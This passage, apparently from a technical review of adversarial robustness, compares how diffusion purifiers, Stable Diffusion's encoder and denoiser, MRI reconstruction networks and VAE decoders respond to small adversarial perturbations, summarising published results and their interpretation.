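In DiffPure's first tests, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% with an L∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design that used no extra data. In another test, where the classifier judged whether faces wore glasses, accuracy under attack was about 90% with DiffPure. When NVAE did the purifying instead, accuracy was 99.43% on ordinary faces and zero under attack. NVAE may have failed because it reproduces faces faithfully, so its copies can include the perturbation. The attack may also have fooled NVAE's encoder.

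Testing DiffPure thoroughly is difficult because an adaptive attack needs gradients through every denoising step. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, the memory needed to compute them, and the randomness of the process. Nie and colleagues had saved memory by approximating the gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) obtains the exact gradient by saving the image after each step and recomputing the rest when needed. Its attack averages gradients over 20 random runs. The paper also tests a purifier that moves the input toward lower energy under an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to realistic images.

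| Defence | Data and L∞ budget | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.64% | 42.75% |
| DiffPure, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.93% | 22% |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.39% | 34% |
| Energy-based purifier | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.90% | 6.08% |

The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, but the CIFAR-10 result agrees with earlier work. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two previous re-evaluations that found 46.84% and 45.83%. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that several studies attribute the high early estimates to obscured gradients. In Nie and colleagues' own tests, removing the randomness from the denoising steps lowered accuracy under attack from 70.64% to 39.86%, close to the accuracy later measured for the random version using exact gradients, so much of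 the apparent benefit of randomness may have come from weakening the attack.

Randomness can also make an attack look too strong if a test stops at the first error, because a purifier sometimes produces an image that the classifier gets wrong by chance. To avoid this, Du and colleagues averaged the classifier's output over 50 purified versions of each image. With this check, they measured 61.57% accuracy against DiffAttack's method, compared with the 46.88% its designers had reported. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports the same difficulty with a weaker, nine-step purifier, for which it estimates a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%.

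DiffPure still gives real protection. With an L2 budget of 0.5, more than enough to defeat an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, attacks using exact gradients reduced accuracy to 70.0% with a single purified version and 77.7% when averaged over 50. The original estimate was 78.6%. DiffPure does worse than adversarial training under an L∞ budget of 8/255, which permits perturbations more than three times as large in L2 norm.

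None of these evaluations established whether the successful attacks exploited the denoiser's errors or moved the image along the manifold. An attack that treated the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, the approximation that broke PixelDefend, left DiffPure's accuracy at 86%. The perturbation therefore does not pass through DiffPure unchanged, and an attacker has to find changes that survive purification. Those could be on-manifold changes that a perfect denoiser would also keep, or off-manifold changes that DiffPure mishandles.

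The protection depends on what the diffusion model has learned. Du and colleagues defended a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on pictures of food. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 7.65%, compared with 35.48% when it was defended by a similar model trained on CIFAR-10. Both models add noise and remove it, so randomness alone cannot explain the difference.

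## The encoder and the denoiser of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, an image generator with publicly available weights, has an encoder trained on clean images and a denoiser trained on codes with added noise. If models are vulnerable because they never train off the data manifold, the encoder should be much easier to attack than the denoiser.

### How latent diffusion works

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which saves computation by removing noise from codes instead of pixels. Its encoder E turns a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 values, into a code of 64 by 64 positions with four values each. The code has 16,384 values, 1/48 as many as the image. A decoder D turns the code back into an image.

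The encoder and decoder form a VAE trained mainly to produce sharp reconstructions. The KL term has a very small weight, so the code contains little noise, which Willetts and colleagues associate with vulnerability.

The denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input over several layers and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry detail across. In training, it receives a noisy version of an image's code z₀,

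z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t depends on the noise level t, as α did in DiffPure. The denoiser learns to predict ε by minimizing the squared error of its prediction. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise, removes the noise in steps under the guidance of a text prompt, and passes the result to the decoder.

SDEdit, a common method for editing photographs, encodes the photograph, adds an adjustable amount of noise to the code, and denoises the result with a new prompt. With Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, a strength setting of 0.3 scales the code to 0.77 of its size and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.64. A strength of 0.7 scales the code to 0.29 of its size and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.96, which preserves much less of the photograph. To imitate a person or an artist's style, users fine-tune the denoiser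 on a few images. Many use LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights without changing the original weights.

### Tools that protect images

Several tools add a faint perturbation to an image before its owner publishes it, so that later attempts to edit or imitate it fail. Here the owner is the attacker and Stable Diffusion is the target. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) introduced PhotoGuard, which offers two attacks. *Mist* (2023) combined an attack on the encoder with the attack from another tool, AdvDM. Glaze protects artists' styles.

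| Tool | Objective for the perturbation δ |
|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | Minimize ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖², where y is a target such as a plain grey image |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | Minimize ‖F(x + δ) − y‖², where F is the whole editing process |
| Glaze | Bring the encoder's features for x + δ close to those of the same artwork in another style |
| AdvDM | Maximize the denoiser's average error on noisy versions of E(x + δ) |
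| Mist | Maximize AdvDM's objective while also bringing E(x + δ) close to E(y), where y is a repeating pattern |

Glaze uses LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, to limit the visible difference. The other tools cap the change to each pixel value, usually at somewhere between 4/255 and 16/255.

PhotoGuard's encoder attack is the targeted latent-space attack of Tabacof and colleagues with a fixed budget. Its diffusion attack takes much more compute because it needs gradients through every denoising step. AdvDM avoids this by sampling random noise levels, which *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* (2024) classifies as a Monte Carlo-based approach. All these tools change pixels, so every perturbation must pass through the encoder, even when the objective measures only the denoiser's error.

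### Evidence that the encoder is the weak point

In *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested which network these attacks exploit. They ran AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist with a budget of 16/255 on anime pictures, artworks, landscapes and portraits. They divided the largest change in the code by the largest change in the pixels, after normalizing both. The ratio was always well above 1 and could reach about 10.

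The ratio of the largest code change to the largest pixel change overstates the typical amplification, because an attack of this kind tends to push most pixels close to the limit, while changes in the code may vary widely. If the changes to the 16,384 code values were Gaussian, the largest would be about four times the typical one, and a ratio of 10 between the maxima would correspond to a typical ratio of about 2.5.

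In *CAT*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied nine protection methods to photographs of faces and found that each moved the code further than Gaussian noise with the same limit per pixel. The noise was somewhat weaker than the limit suggests, because they drew it with a standard deviation equal to the limit and then clipped it to that limit, which leaves a typical change of 72% of the limit. Still, its smaller effect suggests that the encoder, like the VAEs in earlier tests, is steep only in certain off-manifold directions.

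Xue and colleagues next decoded the disturbed code without using the denoiser. The decoded image showed the same defects as the edited one. Both were distorted and colourful with AdvDM, and both showed the target pattern with PhotoGuard and Mist. This is expected because, at the low strengths they used, SDEdit keeps most of the code it receives.

Their measurements of edit quality point the same way. They used FID, for which a higher value means a more effective protection.

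| Protection | FID of the edits at the lowest strength |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| AdvDM | 252 |
| AdvDM without the denoiser's Jacobian | 243 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 342 |
| Mist | 347 |

PhotoGuard did more damage than AdvDM without using the denoiser, and Mist gained almost nothing by adding the denoiser's error to its objective. AdvDM's gradient normally includes the Jacobian of the denoiser. When Xue and colleagues left this factor out (third row of the table), the attack was nearly as effective and took less than half the time. It still used the denoiser's errors to choose a direction, but it did not need to account for how sensitive the denoiser was to changes in its input.

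Finally, Xue and colleagues attacked the codes directly, skipping the encoder. They let each normalized code value change by up to 0.5, about eight times the pixel budget. The denoiser's noise predictions still looked reasonable. They concluded that the denoiser is much more robust than the encoder, and suggested that its random input may be the reason.

The predicted noise is not an ideal measure of success, however. The denoiser's estimate of the clean code is

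(z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t,

where ε̂ is the predicted noise. An error in ε̂ changes this estimate by √(1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t times as much. The factor is 0.83 at the noise level for a strength of 0.3, but 3.3 at 0.7. A prediction can therefore look accurate at a high noise level and still imply a considerably different image.

Two later experiments avoid this difficulty by examining what a fine-tuned denoiser generates. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), Yang, Cao and colleagues attacked codes directly and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them. The attack changed the style of the decoded images somewhat, and the fine-tuned model generated images much like these, with no further breakdown. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a single image until it memorized the image. The model reproduced the codes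 of protected images about as accurately as those of clean or randomly noisy ones.

These results suggest that the protections rarely cause errors in the denoiser. The encoder gives the denoiser the code of a different picture, and the denoiser edits or learns that picture correctly. The failure is then in the encoder, as in a successful targeted attack on a VAE.

### A study that found the opposite

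*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) concluded that the denoising process is the most vulnerable part. The study attacked different modules of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in turn, searching each time for a perturbation that moved the module's output as far as possible from its original value. The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how well the edit of the perturbed photograph matched its prompt, according to CLIP, and how similar it was to the edit of the original photograph. Lower values mean more damage.

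| Module attacked | Match with prompt | Similarity to the normal edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.74 | 1.00 |
| None, random noise added | 34.18 | 0.51 |
| Encoder | 33.82 | 0.49 |
| Denoiser, residual blocks | 29.89 | 0.27 |
| Layer just before the decoder | 33.17 | 0.40 |

The attack on the encoder did little more damage than random noise, while the attack on the denoiser's residual blocks did serious damage. But the study limited the perturbation in pixel space, so the gradients of the denoiser attack also passed through the encoder. The experiment therefore compares attack objectives and cannot show which network amplified the perturbation.

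The weak result for the encoder may come from how the study attacked and tested it. Its attack took only 15 steps and pushed the code away from the original without aiming at a target. Xue and colleagues took 100 steps, and their version of PhotoGuard moved the code toward a disruptive pattern. The study also edited at a strength of 0.7, where the ratio of code to noise is about a quarter of what it is at 0.3. At 0.7, noise can hide a large change in the code, but the denoiser attack searched for changes that still had an effect after the noise was added. On an inpainting model, which regenerates only part of an image, the encoder attack lowered the score for matching the prompt slightly more than the denoiser attack, to 33.0 compared with 33.4.

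The study's transfer tests nevertheless suggest that the denoiser contributes. Encoder attacks built on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 had almost identical effects on any given model, as expected if the three versions share an encoder and so give a perturbed image the same code. But a denoiser attack built on version 2.1 lowered that version's match with the prompt from 32.0 to 28.0, and version 1.5's only from 34.7 to 33.9, close to the effect of random noise. The difference must arise after the encoder, most likely in the denoiser. The study used a fixed random seed, so its attacks may also have exploited particular noise samples that a real editor would not repeat.

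Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, also give the denoiser a role, at least when someone fine-tunes it. Their attack makes the denoiser's output resemble a fixed chaotic pattern. They propose that fine-tuning teaches the denoiser to cancel the errors that the perturbation causes, and that this correction spoils the images it later generates. If so, an error that is consistent across all the protected images would be the easiest to learn, which would explain why their targeted attack worked better than untargeted ones. Peng and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a denoiser which accurately learns distorted codes will also generate distorted images. Both effects could occur together, and in either case the perturbation reaches the denoiser through the encoder.

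### Retraining the encoder

If the encoder is the weak point, retraining it should weaken the protections. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* tests this on Stable Diffusion. The researchers kept the decoder fixed and trained only the encoder, using perturbations of up to 8/255 chosen to damage reconstructions as much as possible. Training used 100,000 images and took about seven hours on four graphics cards. They then edited 100 protected photographs at a strength of 0.5 and measured how much the results differed from edits of the originals.

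| Protection | FID, original encoder | FID, retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 |

Retraining the encoder greatly reduced PhotoGuard's effect, even though PhotoGuard's budget of 16/255 was twice the training budget. Because the denoiser stayed the same, the improvement is strong evidence that the original encoder caused most of the damage. However, the paper does not describe new attacks optimized against the retrained encoder, and these may lower its measured robustness, as happened with many defences for classifiers.

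The training term that preserves the original code space keeps the encoder compatible with the existing denoiser, but it limits robustness. Weakening this term tenfold improved the reconstructions of PhotoGuard images, lowering their FID from 28.5 to 19.9. Removing it raised the FID for clean images from 7.9 to 15.5, worse than the original encoder's 8.8.

Peng and colleagues' method, contrastive adversarial training (CAT), instead adapts the autoencoder to images that already carry a protection. It adds LoRA layers to the encoder and decoder, then trains them to minimize

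‖D(E(x_a)) − x_a‖²,

where x_a is a protected image. The target includes the perturbation, so the autoencoder learns to copy the perturbation faithfully without amplifying it. The codes of the protected images moved back toward those of the clean originals, and the protections lost much of their effect. This agrees with the second premise of the manifold argument, since the failure shrinks once training covers the inputs that caused it. It does not establish that the adapted encoder would resist a new attack.

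### Diffusion without an encoder

Some diffusion models work directly on pixels and have no separate encoder. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) attacked models with and without a separate encoder by altering images to maximize the denoiser's error, then edited the altered images. The table gives the FID of the edits at each perturbation budget.

| Model | Works on | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
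|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Codes | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | Codes | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, first stage | Pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, second stage | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

DiT and Guided Diffusion are the most comparable pair, since both were trained on ImageNet photographs and work at 256 pixels a side. The largest attack raised DiT's FID by 89 and Guided Diffusion's by 1. Attacks through the entire editing process also failed on the pixel models. With a perturbation of 16/255, other measures of image similarity fell slightly for these models, but the edits remained usable. Xue and Chen could also remove the protections with a pixel model, but not with a latent model.

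Yang and colleagues likewise argue that pixel-space diffusion lacks the vulnerable component. When they attacked a pixel denoiser, the values for clean and altered images were similar in the first half of the U-Net, diverged in the second half, and converged again near the output. They suggest that the U-Net's shortcuts reduce the error by bringing in less disturbed values from earlier layers. They also argue that in purification an attacker can influence little beyond fine detail, because a diffusion model fixes the overall structure of an image at high noise levels and a purifier adds only moderate noise.

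A pixel denoiser can resist these attacks and still be vulnerable to others. In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) damaged edits by pixel-space models with an attack on the U-Net's internal features. They made the perturbation by encoding an image with an unrelated VAE, changing the code and decoding the result. They describe the resulting changes as perceptual, and found that diffusion models resist pixel-level attacks better than these changes.

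This attack works through a VAE, so it may partly move the image along the manifold, and even an ideal denoiser would preserve such a change. The attack also limited the perturbation by its effect on a classifier's features instead of by a maximum change per pixel, so its success is not directly comparable with the failures in Xue and Chen's tests.

### Newer image encoders

The encoders in newer image editors compress less than Stable Diffusion's. According to *Copying As Defense* (2026), the encoder of FLUX.1 Kontext reduces each side of the image eightfold and stores 16 values per position. FIBO Edit uses the Wan 2.2 video encoder, which reduces each side sixteenfold and stores 48 values per position. The code has 12 times fewer values than the image in FLUX.1 Kontext and 16 times fewer in FIBO Edit, compared with 48 times fewer in Stable Diffusion. The paper's comparisons include PhotoGuard's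 encoder attack on both editors.

Attacks still affect current editors. *BlurGuard* (2025) built protections for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev with a budget of 16/255, and found that they worked better than earlier protections after attempts to remove them. The perturbations that *VETO* (2026) optimized against FLUX.2 also protected images from a smaller editor in the same family.

*Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) shows that shrinking a protected photograph before editing it can weaken such perturbations. It tested the protections on FLUX.2 models and scored each by the LPIPS change in the edits. None of the published protections scored above 0.097 in the worst case. Optimizing a perturbation over several image sizes helped. With this addition, PhotoGuard's encoder attack averaged 0.146 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.247 at 8/255 on the smallest editor. Attacking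 the encoder alone can thus still change the output of a recent model.

The study's own method reached a worst case of 0.463 on that editor, and the same photographs scored 0.386 on one whose denoiser is eight times larger. This score measures the whole editor, so it doesn't show how far the encoder moved the code. *DiE-VL* (2026) concludes that existing defences remain ineffective when one protected image must withstand both changes of editor and ordinary processing such as compression. An encoder can therefore be vulnerable to a perturbation made for it but not to a slightly altered version of it.

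### What could explain the difference

Training on noisy inputs is the explanation closest to the manifold argument. The denoiser is trained on codes displaced in every direction, while Stable Diffusion's encoder is trained with almost no such displacement. Xue and Chen attribute the robustness of pixel models to training on noisy inputs. The retrained encoder's robustness is also evidence that off-manifold training helps, but that encoder was trained on adversarial perturbations, so it does not show that random noise would be enough.

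Random noise during editing is another possible explanation, because an attacker has to find a perturbation that works for noise not yet drawn. *SimAC* (2024) found that attack gradients are nearly zero at high noise levels, where the noise hides most of the code, so an attack that averages over all levels wastes much of its computation. This could make the denoiser look more robust than it is, as randomness did in early tests of DiffPure.

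Compression may also contribute to the encoder's vulnerability. Suppose that typical code values and pixel values are normalized to the same size. Since the code has 48 times fewer values, the encoder shrinks the length of a typical image by a factor of √48, or about 7. If it preserved the length of an off-manifold perturbation, that perturbation would become about seven times larger relative to the image. The same thing happens in the linear autoencoder whose encoder shrank the data. It doesn't happen in a denoiser, because the input and output are the same size. But compression can't be the full explanation, because the retrained encoder compresses just as much and the existing protections were far less effective against it.

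The networks also have different tasks. The encoder has to produce a code that distinguishes one image from another, whereas the denoiser predicts noise that is already present in its input. Comparing the distance between codes with the error in predicted noise may therefore exaggerate the difference in robustness, because an attack can count as a success on one measure and a failure on the other.

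The most useful experiment would be to retrain Stable Diffusion's encoder to map images with random pixel noise to the codes of the clean images. Researchers would keep the architecture, compression and denoiser the same, and train a control encoder for equally long without noise. They would then compute new attacks against each encoder. If the noise-trained encoder were much more robust, noisy training would be the main explanation, since neither encoder uses random noise when it encodes a photograph.

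Researchers could test the effect of randomness by attacking the denoiser twice with the same budget in the code, once with noise the attacker knows in advance and once with fresh noise. They could test compression by training encoders with 4, 16 and 48 values per position on the same images. All the attacks should aim to change the final decoded image, so that different objectives don't affect the comparison. Measuring the encoder's gain separately along and away from the manifold would show whether noisy training mainly reduces the off-manifold response, as the manifold argument predicts.

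## Learned decoders and small changes to their input

Medical imaging is a clean test of the decoder version of the manifold argument because a scanner does the encoding, so a learned encoder cannot cause any failure.

### Networks that reconstruct medical scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures spatial frequencies, which a reconstruction method turns into an image. If x is the true image, the measurements are y = Ax, where the matrix A describes the scanner. To save time, scanners often measure only some of the frequencies. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image with 65,536 pixels and a scan that measures a quarter of its frequencies, or 16,384 values. The image can then change in 49,152 independent directions without affecting the measurements. These directions span the null space, or kernel, of A.

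The measurements are the code, and the reconstruction method is the decoder. If brain scans vary in a few hundred independent ways, their measurements occupy only a small part of the 16,384 dimensions, and nearly every direction leads to codes unlike those in the training set. The decoder version of the argument depends on such directions, which are plentiful here but were scarce in a VAE with 20 code coordinates.

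Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested four networks for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs an image from X-ray projections. For a network f and an image x, their main attack looks for a perturbation r that maximizes

½‖f(Ax + Ar) − x‖² − ½λ‖r‖²,

where λ sets the price of a larger perturbation. Because r is a change to the image, anyone can compare x and x + r by eye.

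An invisible perturbation made Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, produce false details that a doctor could not easily dismiss. Larger perturbations, still almost invisible, made its reconstruction nearly unrecognizable. For AUTOMAP, a network for brain scans, Antun and colleagues drew a small heart symbol on the image and perturbed the measurements. As the perturbation grew, the symbol faded from the reconstruction and then vanished. A network for knee scans also produced misleading artefacts, and one of the CT networks was moderately unstable. The same perturbations hardly affected a classical, untrained method.

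Antun and colleagues present these results mainly as pictures, which makes the gain hard to judge. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, give numbers for two widely used networks, UNet and VarNet. Their attack tries to insert a short white line in the middle of the reconstruction and leave the rest unchanged. It can change each measurement by at most 10⁻⁶, but this limit is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the measurements. The perturbation's size is easier to judge from how much it changes the blurry image produced by applying an inverse Fourier transform to the raw data. The table gives the average root-mean-square change, relative to the size of the image.

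| Network | Scans | Change in the raw image | Change in the network's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | Knee, one coil | 1% | 17% |
| UNet | Knee, several coils | 2% | 23% |
| UNet | Brain, several coils | 1% | 76% |
| VarNet | Knee, several coils | 2% | 42% |
| VarNet | Brain, several coils | 1% | 10% |

The networks amplified the perturbation roughly 10 to 76 times. These ratios are imprecise because they come from rounded figures, and the result for UNet on brain scans varied greatly between images. The damage often spread far beyond the white line, and in some knee scans the shape of the joint changed.

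### Why an accurate decoder may have to be steep

Gottschling and colleagues proved that accuracy alone can force a decoder to have a high gain. Suppose a decoder recovers two images to within η, and the measurements of the two images are at most η apart. If the distance between the images is D, their reconstructions must be at least D − 2η apart, since each reconstruction is within η of its own image. A change of at most η in the measurements therefore changes the output by at least D − 2η, so the gain is at least

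(D − 2η) / η.

For two images at distance 1 and η = 0.01, this is 0.98/0.01 = 98. The proof applies to any continuous decoder, whether or not it is a neural network.

Both images can be ordinary data, such as a brain with a tumour and the same brain without one. The decoder may well have received their measurements as codes in training. The scanner shrinks the difference between the images a hundredfold, and an accurate decoder has to enlarge it again. Training constrains the decoder at these codes by requiring different outputs for two nearly identical inputs. The instability therefore comes from data on the manifold and doesn't depend on the second premise of the manifold argument.

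Gottschling and colleagues showed this with a tumour that had an L2 norm of 0.4 in the image but changed the measurements by only 0.0056. They trained a network to recover the brain both with and without the tumour, which requires a gain of about 70. A small change to the measurements then made the tumour appear in the healthy brain, and another made it disappear from the diseased one. A classical method was stable on the same measurements but did not recover the tumour.

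The same inequality also gives a lower bound on the error of a stable decoder. If the two images are D apart, their measurements are m apart, and the decoder's gain is at most L, then its error is at least (D − Lm)/2 on one or both images. With D = 1, m = 0.01 and a gain of at most 10, that error is at least 0.45. A decoder this stable must miss the tumour in one patient, show a tumour that the other patient does not have, or produce something in between.

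*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to false details in general. If a decoder returns only realistic images that could have produced the measurements, given the noise, then its false details can be no larger than the largest distance between two such images. Iagaru and colleagues also prove that an overly stable decoder will transfer some small false details from one image to another. Neither result depends on an attacker. The paper cites a clinical study in which a deep learning method introduced new artefacts in 84.8% of accelerated MRI sequences, although overall image quality was rarely worse than with standard scans.

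Random noise usually changes the reconstruction less than an attack of the same size. Noise of length 0.01, spread over 16,384 measurements, typically has a component of less than 0.0001 along the line between the two sets of measurements, where the gain of 98 applies. Gottschling and colleagues prove that harmful perturbations fill a small ball, so random noise has some chance of landing there, but their general theorem does not establish how large that chance is. For Deep MRI, the chance was not negligible. They added random noise to an image and found a false dark area in the reconstruction, both with the worst of 100 samples and with a single sample.

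The theorem does not explain all of Antun and colleagues' results. It concerns a jump from one accurate reconstruction to another, but their largest perturbations to Deep MRI's input produced images that clearly did not look like a heart. A better explanation for those failures would be that the decoder is unconstrained on measurements unlike those it was trained on.

### Trained networks compared with classical methods

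In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Genzel, Macdonald and März disputed the conclusion that trained networks are typically unstable. They pointed out that Antun and colleagues had optimized perturbations only against networks, then tested the classical method with those same perturbations. A fair comparison should test each method with perturbations optimized against it.

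They trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimization, a classical method that finds the image that fits the measurements with the least variation in brightness between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the average reconstruction error on real knee scans, as a percentage of the length of the image vector. ItNet is a network that repeatedly checks its reconstruction against the measurements.

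| Method | No added noise | Adversarial noise of 1% | Adversarial noise of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.4% | 10.3% | 13.0% |
| UNet | 8.2% | 8.7% | 9.8% |
| ItNet | 7.1% | 7.7% | 9.2% |

The networks were more accurate than the classical method, total variation, at every noise level, and their errors grew more slowly. On artificial images of ellipses, the methods were about equally robust. UNet's error was 20.4% with 8% adversarial noise and 3.7% with random noise of the same size. For total variation, the errors were 20.7% and 5.5%. Adversarial noise can therefore cause much larger errors than random noise even in a method without a trained network.

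Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, found the same pattern with two trained networks, a classical method and an untrained network fitted to each scan separately. Perturbations made for a trained network hurt it badly and the classical method only mildly, as Antun and colleagues had reported, but perturbations made for the classical method hurt that method badly and the trained network only mildly. Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the methods, because no attack is certain to find the worst perturbation, and their attacks may have come closer for some methods than for others.

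A classical method has no training set, so its sensitivity to chosen perturbations cannot come from a lack of examples off the data manifold. At least part of the vulnerability must come from the measurements, which leave some features of the image almost undetermined. Genzel and colleagues also found that when the scan omitted whole lines of frequencies, as in a well-known MRI competition, both total variation and a trained network became less robust and produced line-shaped artefacts.

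But training matters too. Genzel and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the measurements during training and kept the clean image as the target, much as in a denoising autoencoder. When they left the noise out, ItNet's error on MNIST digits rose steeply at about 15% adversarial noise, and a UNet for CT amplified almost imperceptible distortions in its input. This is the best evidence in medical imaging for the decoder version of the argument, because the added noise trains the decoder on codes that real images alone would never produce.

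Training with noise is consistent with the theorem, because it can make the decoder less accurate on images that are hard to tell apart. Take the two images at distance 1 with measurements 0.01 apart, and suppose they are equally common. If training adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 along the line between the measurements, the decoder with the lowest squared error has a gain of at most 1 along that line. It also reconstructs both images as almost exactly their average, with an error of about 0.495 on each. In the tumour example, both patients would appear to have a faint tumour. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) makes a compatible theoretical argument that networks often cannot be highly accurate when there is very little noise, but can be very robust relative to the noise when there is a lot.

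The adversarial effects that remained after noisy training looked more like movement along the manifold. On the ellipse images, strong adversarial noise made ItNet produce false ellipses, and total variation produced the same ones when Genzel and colleagues gave it the same measurements. The perturbation had put real evidence of ellipses into the measurements, so a decoder that ignored it would also have missed true ellipses of the same strength.

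Genzel and colleagues suspected that the networks in the earlier study had been trained without noise. But Antun and colleagues state that AUTOMAP's training data included noisy measurements, and AUTOMAP was still unstable, so a lack of noise in training cannot fully explain the instability. The two groups also judged success differently. Genzel and colleagues used L2 error, and they acknowledge that a false tumour may add little to the L2 error of a whole scan even if it is obvious to a doctor.

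Buğday and colleagues write that researchers have still not reached a consensus. Their networks were far less stable than those of Genzel and colleagues, and the training data could be one reason. They used existing networks for the fastMRI collection of scans. Researchers usually make training pairs for such data by discarding frequencies from a complete scan, so the input and the target contain the same noise. Genzel and colleagues warn that this amounts to training without noise. Retraining the same networks with added noise and repeating the attack would test this explanation.

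### Gaps in a VAE's code space

A VAE's decoder can receive codes far from any it was trained on, even though its training codes include noise. The KL term applies to each image's code distribution separately, so it does not guarantee that the distributions of all the images together fill the prior evenly.

Suppose a code has one coordinate, and the encoder places half of the images around −1 and half around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. All the codes together have mean 0 and a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, like the prior. But the prior puts 38% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, where fewer than one training code in a million falls. Generating images by sampling from the prior will therefore often give the decoder a code from this gap.

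The KL term does discourage such gaps. Widening both groups to a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower the term from 2.3 to 0.8 and largely close the gap. But wider groups overlap, which makes reconstruction worse, so whether the gap closes depends on the weight of each term. If the KL term has a weight of 0.1, closing the gap reduces its contribution to the loss by only 0.15.

An unfamiliar code can produce a strange image without the decoder being steep. In this example, the decoder has to change from one kind of image to another somewhere between codes −1 and 1. If the two kinds are 10 apart and the change is even, the gain is 5. If the encoder had placed them at codes 0.02 apart, the gain would have to be at least 500. A wide gap lets the decoder change gradually. The decoder is steepest where unrelated images have neighbouring codes, as in the theorem on scanners and in the lookup-table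 codes that Willetts and colleagues blamed for the vulnerability of VAEs.

### One shift that changes every face

In *LatentPoison*, Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017) attacked a VAE's codes. They used a sender and a receiver, as Kos and colleagues had, but their attacker alters the code on its way to the receiver instead of altering the original image. This means only the decoder receives an altered input.

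The VAE had 200 code coordinates and was trained on CelebA faces with a weight of 0.1 on the KL term. The attacker learns a single vector Δz that should turn a non-smiling face into a smiling one when added to its code, and do the reverse when subtracted. The attack minimizes a classifier's error on the opposite label, plus the norm of Δz to keep the shift small. It requires the codes and the classifier's output, but not the VAE's weights.

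The table gives the classifier's average confidence in the intended label for a VAE that trained normally and an attack that penalized the L2 norm.

| Intended label | Original faces | Ordinary reconstructions | Reconstructions after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| No smile | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The same shift worked on almost every face, and most of the altered faces looked like ordinary reconstructions. Creswell and colleagues attribute this to the nearly linear structure of the code space, where points on a straight line between two faces' codes decode to plausible faces. The attack also worked when they learned the shift while the VAE was still training.

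They then asked whether the receiver could notice the shift. Under the prior, 0.5% of each coordinate's values fall outside the range −2.807 to 2.807. A shift of 1 raises this to 4%, a shift of 2 to about 20% and a shift of 5 to 98%. By this test, only some of their attacks were likely to escape detection.

The test checks one coordinate at a time, so it is poor at detecting a shift spread across many. If Δz moved all 200 coordinates by 0.3, its length would be 4.2, but each coordinate would still look normal. The squared length of a typical code would rise from about 200 to 218, an increase of less than one standard deviation. A receiver who knew the direction of Δz could detect the shift easily, but without that knowledge it would be much harder.

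LatentPoison therefore provides little support for the decoder version of the argument. The decoder turned the altered code into a convincing face with a different expression, which is what it should do if the new code represents a smiling person. Some direction in the code space has to control smiling, or the VAE could not reconstruct smiles. It would be stronger evidence if a small shift into a gap changed the image much more than a shift of the same length from one familiar code to another. Creswell and colleagues did not make that comparison.

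### A photograph hidden in a map

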